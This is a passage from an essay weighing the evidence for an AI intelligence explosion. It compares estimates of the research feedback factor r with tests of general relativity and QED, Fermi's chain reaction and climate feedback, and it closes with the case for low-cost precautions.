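| 0.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured the correlation among takeoff forecasts, but it is probably high, because most rely on the same growth equation, a few overlapping estimates of r, and METR's time horizons. For example, the November update to *AI 2027* moves every author's forecast to 2027 and gives one METR report as the biggest single reason. If that report is wrong, those forecasts are all likely to be wrong.

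Commercial interest is harder to correct for. Employees of AI companies may gain if investors believe AI will soon improve itself. But Chan and colleagues also ask governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated research, and to find ways to constrain an explosion. People usually deserve more trust when they argue for rules that would burden their own employer, although a large company can sometimes benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to follow. That makes little difference here, because 18 of the 22 authors list no AI company affiliation and signed the same text.

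The most serious problem is the lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts of a 70 percent chance of rain can check whether it rained about 70 percent of the time. Nobody can check their takeoff forecasts this way, because a takeoff happens at most once.

Experts can practise on questions that resolve sooner, such as next year's test scores, but this has not yet helped identify whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks much as everyone else did.

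## How the evidence compares with that for established physics

Unlike takeoff forecasters, physicists can check the same prediction repeatedly. Two theories in physics have passed an unusual number of such checks: general relativity, which is Einstein's theory of gravity, and quantum electrodynamics (QED), which describes how light interacts with electrically charged particles.

### A century of tests of gravity

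Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly swings around the Sun. The mismatch with Newton's theory that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced in 1859 is that it swings slightly too fast, by 43 arcseconds per century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. Will (2014), in *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment*, lists explanations that people proposed, including an unseen planet, Vulcan, and a small change to Newton's law. None of them worked. General relativity gives the extra swing per orbit as:

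6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein already knew the figure he had to match, so this was not a prediction. But he could not adjust the quantities in the formula to fit that figure, because astronomers had measured them all for other purposes.

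Before anyone had measured the bending of starlight, general relativity predicted that light grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. This was twice the value from older calculations, which treated light as particles falling under Newton's gravity. Arthur Eddington and other astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and their result made Einstein famous, although Will puts its accuracy at only 30 percent. If that was the standard error (the typical size of the error), a measurement of exactly 1.75 arcseconds would have favoured Einstein's value over half that value by a likelihood ratio of only about 4, and over no bending by about 260. Later eclipse measurements were not much better, ranging from half to twice Einstein's value.

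Radio signals eventually settled the matter. In 2002, signals between the Earth and the Cassini spacecraft passed close to the Sun, whose gravity delays them by an amount that depends on the same number as the bending does. The result, published in 2003, agreed with general relativity to within 0.0012 percent. The half-size value was more than 40,000 standard errors from the measured one.

*Strong-field Gravity Tests with the Double Pulsar* (Kramer, Stairs and colleagues, 2021) tested general relativity where gravity is very strong. The researchers spent 16 years timing radio pulses from two collapsed stars that orbit each other every 2.45 hours. General relativity predicts that the pair loses energy by giving off gravitational waves, and the measured loss matches the prediction to within 0.013 percent. They measured seven effects of relativity in this system. Two are enough to work out the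 stars' masses, so the others could have contradicted the theory. The same data practically rule out TeVeS, a rival theory that changes the law of gravity to avoid the need for dark matter.

General relativity also requires all materials to fall equally fast. In *MICROSCOPE mission*, Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022) compared titanium and platinum alloys as they fell around the Earth inside a French satellite between 2016 and 2018. They found no difference to within a few parts in 10¹⁵. A second pair of masses, both platinum, served as a control. The researchers also added fake signals to the data to check that their analysis would find a real one.

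Gravitational waves from colliding black holes and neutron stars provide another way to test general relativity. In *GWTC-5.0*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) used 168 such events their detectors had recorded since 2015. When they subtracted the best-fitting predicted signals, only ordinary detector noise remained. One combined analysis, of how newly merged black holes settle down, gave a result some way from the theory's prediction, possibly because few events were suitable. Overall, they found no evidence against general relativity.

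### The magnetism of the electron

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet. Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 gives its strength as exactly 1 in a standard unit, and QED adds a series of ever smaller corrections. The first is α/2π, where α, the fine-structure constant, measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. This correction raises the prediction to 1.00116. Physicists have calculated four further rounds, along with small contributions from other forces. These are the prediction in *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) and the measurement by Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*:

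| | Strength of the electron's magnetism |
|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.00115965218023 |
| Measured | 1.00115965218059 |

Fan and colleagues held a single electron in a magnetic field. They did not refer to earlier measurements or the prediction while they worked, so they could not steer their result towards the expected answer. Their result agreed with one that members of the group had obtained in 2008 with different equipment at another university.

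The predicted and measured values differ by 2.3 standard errors, which is not alarming. A bigger problem is that the prediction depends on the fine-structure constant, and the two best measurements of that constant, one with caesium atoms and one with rubidium, disagree by 5.5 standard errors. Until someone explains the disagreement, Fan and colleagues conclude only that theory and measurement agree to about 0.7 parts in a trillion, which is equivalent to an error of about a quarter of a millimetre in the distance to the Moon.

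Neither theory is complete. Nobody knows how to turn general relativity into a consistent quantum theory, as Touboul and colleagues point out, and QED covers only one of the forces of nature. But any theory that replaces them will have to make almost exactly the same predictions wherever physicists have tested them.

### Scoring the takeoff case

Precision is only part of what makes this evidence strong. The theories gave exact numbers before most of the measurements, unrelated methods agreed, other teams repeated the work, and rival explanations failed. The case for a fast takeoff does worse on each count:

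| | General relativity and QED | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact predictions in advance | The bending of starlight, the electron's magnetism | A few dated scenarios, and wide ranges for r |
| Independent methods | Planets, spacecraft, pulsars, falling metal, colliding black holes | Many kinds of evidence, but estimates of r share data and assumptions |
| Replication | Different teams and instruments over a century | Little, and outsiders cannot repeat measurements made inside companies |
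| Rivals eliminated | Vulcan, half-size bending, TeVeS | Few: a temporary speed-up, a lasting one and an explosion all remain possible |

The case for a fast takeoff has had some predictive success. Good wrote in 1965 that machines would help to design better machines, and they now do. But someone who expected AI to become an ordinary engineering tool would have predicted the same thing. *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, which made its predictions easier to prove wrong, and in its first year AI advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That error is about as large as the margin of error in Eddington's 1919 measurement, but better instruments could reduce Eddington's uncertainty, while the error in *AI 2027* was in the prediction itself.

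The evidence for a fast takeoff falls furthest short of that for established physics in ruling out rival hypotheses. Astronomers could look for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, and they found no such planet. The rivals to an intelligence explosion are harder to rule out because they predict nearly the same things until AI takes over most of the research. Models of an intelligence explosion are also easier to adjust to fit the evidence. General relativity's formula for Mercury's orbit has no adjustable numbers, whereas Tadepalli's simulation has six uncertain ones.

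### Five standard errors and a seventh of one

Particle physicists require a result to lie at least five standard errors, or five sigma, from what known physics predicts before they announce a discovery. Chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme no more than 3 times in 10 million (Lyons, 2013, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*).

The threshold is high partly because physicists search for new effects in so many places. Chance produces a four-sigma result about once in 32,000 tries, but *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) cites a calculation that physicists hunting for new particles examined enough graphs to expect several such flukes every year.

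Tadepalli's estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equal steps, a 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. So:

standard error = ln(2.52 / 0.45) / 3.92 ≈ 0.44

distance above 1 = ln(1.07) / 0.44 ≈ 0.15 standard errors

The estimate from computer chess is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it about 1.1 standard errors below 1.

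These distances translate into likelihood ratios. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a result that lies z standard errors from some value can favour another value over it by at most e^(z²/2):

| Result | Distance from the value in question | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A discovery in particle physics | 5 standard errors | 270,000 |
| Tadepalli's estimate of r | 0.15 above 1 | 1.01 |
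| The chess estimate of r | 1.1 below 1 | 1.9 |

In Tadepalli's simulations, r was above 1 in 56 percent of cases, which is almost no evidence about whether the true value is above or below 1. The chess result slightly favors a value below 1.

A likelihood ratio of 270,000 would take someone from even odds to near certainty, but someone who had given the claim one chance in a million would still be only 21 percent sure. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) criticises the five-sigma rule because it requires the same evidence for every claim, however surprising. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) contrasts the Higgs boson, which most particle physicists expected to exist before its discovery, with particles that travel faster than light.

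If the true value of r is 1.07, it would take about a thousand independent estimates as good as Tadepalli's to place it five standard errors above 1. If it is 2, ten would be enough. The first few years would look much the same with an r of 1.07 as with an r of 0.93, so it is more useful to ask whether r is closer to 2 or to 0.5. Even on that question, Tadepalli's estimate favours 2 over 0.5 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

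Standard errors also include only the errors that researchers know about. The two measurements of the fine-structure constant differ by more than the threshold for a discovery, probably because at least one contains an undiscovered mistake. The same limit applies to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast. Based on the 95 percent interval in METR's main analysis, that result is about four standard errors above no change, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures as low as 1.1 times.

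### A chain reaction that people predicted

Comparing a takeoff with a law of physics is somewhat unfair, because physicists can repeat a test of gravity, while a takeoff is a single event that may never happen. But a forecast of an unprecedented event can still have strong evidence behind it, as the forecast of the first nuclear chain reaction did.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues first measured k in trial piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. Measurements on a pile at Columbia University in 1941 implied that k would be about 0.87 even in a pile of unlimited size. Purer materials and better designs raised it above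 1 the following year.

Below the threshold, a pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1 − k), just as feedback multiplies the pace of AI research. Builders can therefore measure k safely after every few layers and work out how many more will bring it to 1.

Fermi calculated that the Chicago pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. On 2 December 1942 the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each earlier step the neutron level rose and then settled, but before the last one Fermi predicted that it would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

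In Fermi's pile, each round of fission produced only 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last (k = 1.0006), and growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Fermi therefore had to know how long each round took as well as whether the reaction would grow. Anyone who forecasts an AI takeoff likewise has to know how long each round of improvement takes as well as whether the improvements will compound.

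AI research today is a little like one of Fermi's trial piles. Naam estimates the strength of its feedback loop at 0.1 to 0.2, and METR's central figures imply about 0.4. Fermi could extrapolate from small piles because a neutron behaves the same way in a large one. But AI research changes as AI takes over more of it, and new bottlenecks may appear. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and that we understand AI too poorly to make a prediction like Fermi's.

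AI companies could still copy part of the method by measuring the strength of the loop after each new model. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 as AI did more of the research would be much better evidence for an explosion than a single reading of 0.4. If the strength stayed at 0.4 as AI's share of the research grew, that would count against an explosion.

### A warming whose size is uncertain

Climate science is another comparison because it has a well-understood mechanism and an uncertain result. Physicists have known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, so adding it to the air warms the planet, but the amount of warming is harder to work out. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would eventually cause 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range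 of 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021.

Much of the uncertainty comes from feedback. Warm air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. Without any feedback, doubling the carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 degrees of warming. With a feedback of strength f, the total is:

warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

This gives 2.4 degrees if f is 0.5, 3 degrees if f is 0.6, and 4 degrees if f is 0.7. A modest uncertainty about the feedback produces a large uncertainty about the result, as it does in AI research.

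As with climate change, the basic mechanism behind a fast takeoff exists, because AI does help people build better AI. But every value in the climate range means warming, and f is always below 1, while the range for r includes both accelerating and slowing progress. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they couldn't tell whether f was 0.6 or 1.1, since a value above 1 would mean runaway warming.

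Climate scientists also narrowed their range by combining evidence from different sources, such as thermometer records, the physics of clouds and the temperatures of past ice ages. An error in one need not affect the others. Estimates of r don't yet draw on such separate sources of evidence, although experiments with automated researchers could provide one.

### Whether takeoff claims can fail a test

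Critics have gone further and argued that some claims about superintelligence can't be tested at all. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They complain that the book relies on parables instead of data and compare its method to theology. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They also say that whenever new evidence seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two replied that it had always fitted their theory.

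This charge is mostly about the goals AI will have, not how fast it will improve. But Barnett and colleagues' own view depends on how fast AI improves. They expect people to make AI safe by using it, noticing problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. That works only if AI spends long enough at intermediate levels of ability for people to learn from its mistakes. They expect it to do so because most technologies develop gradually, which is a reasonable starting point but is itself an argument from analogy.

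The charge is fairly strong against foom. If an unremarkable system can become superhuman within hours, years of steady progress beforehand are no evidence against foom, and there may be no warning signs to check. The charge is weaker against the milder claim that Chan and colleagues make, which would be wrong if AI took over nearly all of the research and progress continued at the old pace. Erdil was also first author on the chess estimate of r, which could have come out well above 1 but came out below it.

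One reader replied to the essay that logical arguments are a legitimate way to learn about future risks, so it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence. This is partly right, since an engineer can show that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without waiting for it to happen. But the engineer relies on measurements of the strength of steel, and nobody has measured the returns to AI research nearly as well.

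El Louadi (2025) makes a simpler objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi writes that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major advance in AI design. Spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

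The test scores are weak evidence because they are capped at 100 percent, so a model that already scores 90 cannot gain another 16 points however much it improves. Some of the record is also out of date, because in 2026 AI produced the main ideas behind new algorithms and proofs, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. But no AI system has improved itself through many generations without levelling off, so El Louadi's central observation still holds.

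The weight these uneventful decades deserve depends on what a person expected. Suppose someone in 1965 thought an intelligence explosion had a 50 percent chance of ever happening and, if it did happen, was equally likely to come in any of the next hundred years. After 60 years without one, their estimate should fall to 29 percent. Someone who thought it could begin only after AI could do most AI research should hardly change their mind, because no AI could do that during those years. Similarly, Fermi calculated that the Chicago pile would sustain a reaction at the 57th layer, so the fact that it didn't do so in the first 56 was no reason to doubt him.

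That defence works only until AI does most of the research. After that, each year without a marked acceleration will count heavily against a fast takeoff. Anyone who then argues that the real threshold is a little higher should say in advance what it is.

### Believing and preparing

Physicists use different standards for different decisions. They ask for five sigma before they claim a new particle, but they usually treat 95 percent confidence as enough to exclude one. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) gives several reasons for this, including the embarrassment of withdrawing a spectacular claim. It also repeats physicist Glen Cowan's remark that people who are 95 percent sure their car keys aren't in the kitchen should start looking elsewhere, which makes sense even though they haven't proved the keys aren't there.

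Precautions often make sense at much lower probabilities. A precaution is worth taking if:

probability of the event × loss it would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $1 million, and the barrier would prevent $50 million of damage in a major flood. The barrier is worth building if the chance of such a flood during its lifetime is above 2 percent, so the town's engineers can recommend it even if they think a flood is unlikely.

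The evidence about r is far too weak to support the claim that an intelligence explosion is coming. It may still be enough to justify measures that impose little burden, such as Ord's suggestion that governments require companies to report how long each round of improvement takes. Stopping AI development altogether would sacrifice much more, including whatever medicines and discoveries it would have produced, so justifying it requires a higher probability of disaster, a larger loss if disaster occurs, or good evidence that nothing less drastic would work. A fast takeoff would not necessarily be a disaster, so the relevant probability is that it happens *and* causes harm that the precaution would prevent.

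Justifying precautions by multiplying a disaster's probability by its death toll can go wrong when the claimed toll is enormous. If a disaster would kill a trillion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it means a thousand expected deaths, and almost any precaution seems worthwhile. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance by thinking about it, so the result depends on a number that is more or less made up. The argument for preparing is much better when there is evidence that the probability isn't tiny. Estimates of r on both sides of 1 provide some evidence of this for the milder kind of takeoff, but not for foom.

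Waiting for better evidence is also riskier for AI than for physics. Physicists could safely take from 1919 to 2003 to measure the Sun's effect on light precisely. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's model, the efficiency of AI software would double about seven times in that time, so the assessors would be describing systems already far out of date.

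Fermi took precautions before he knew whether his calculation was right. While his team added the 57th layer, rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium kept the reaction from starting.
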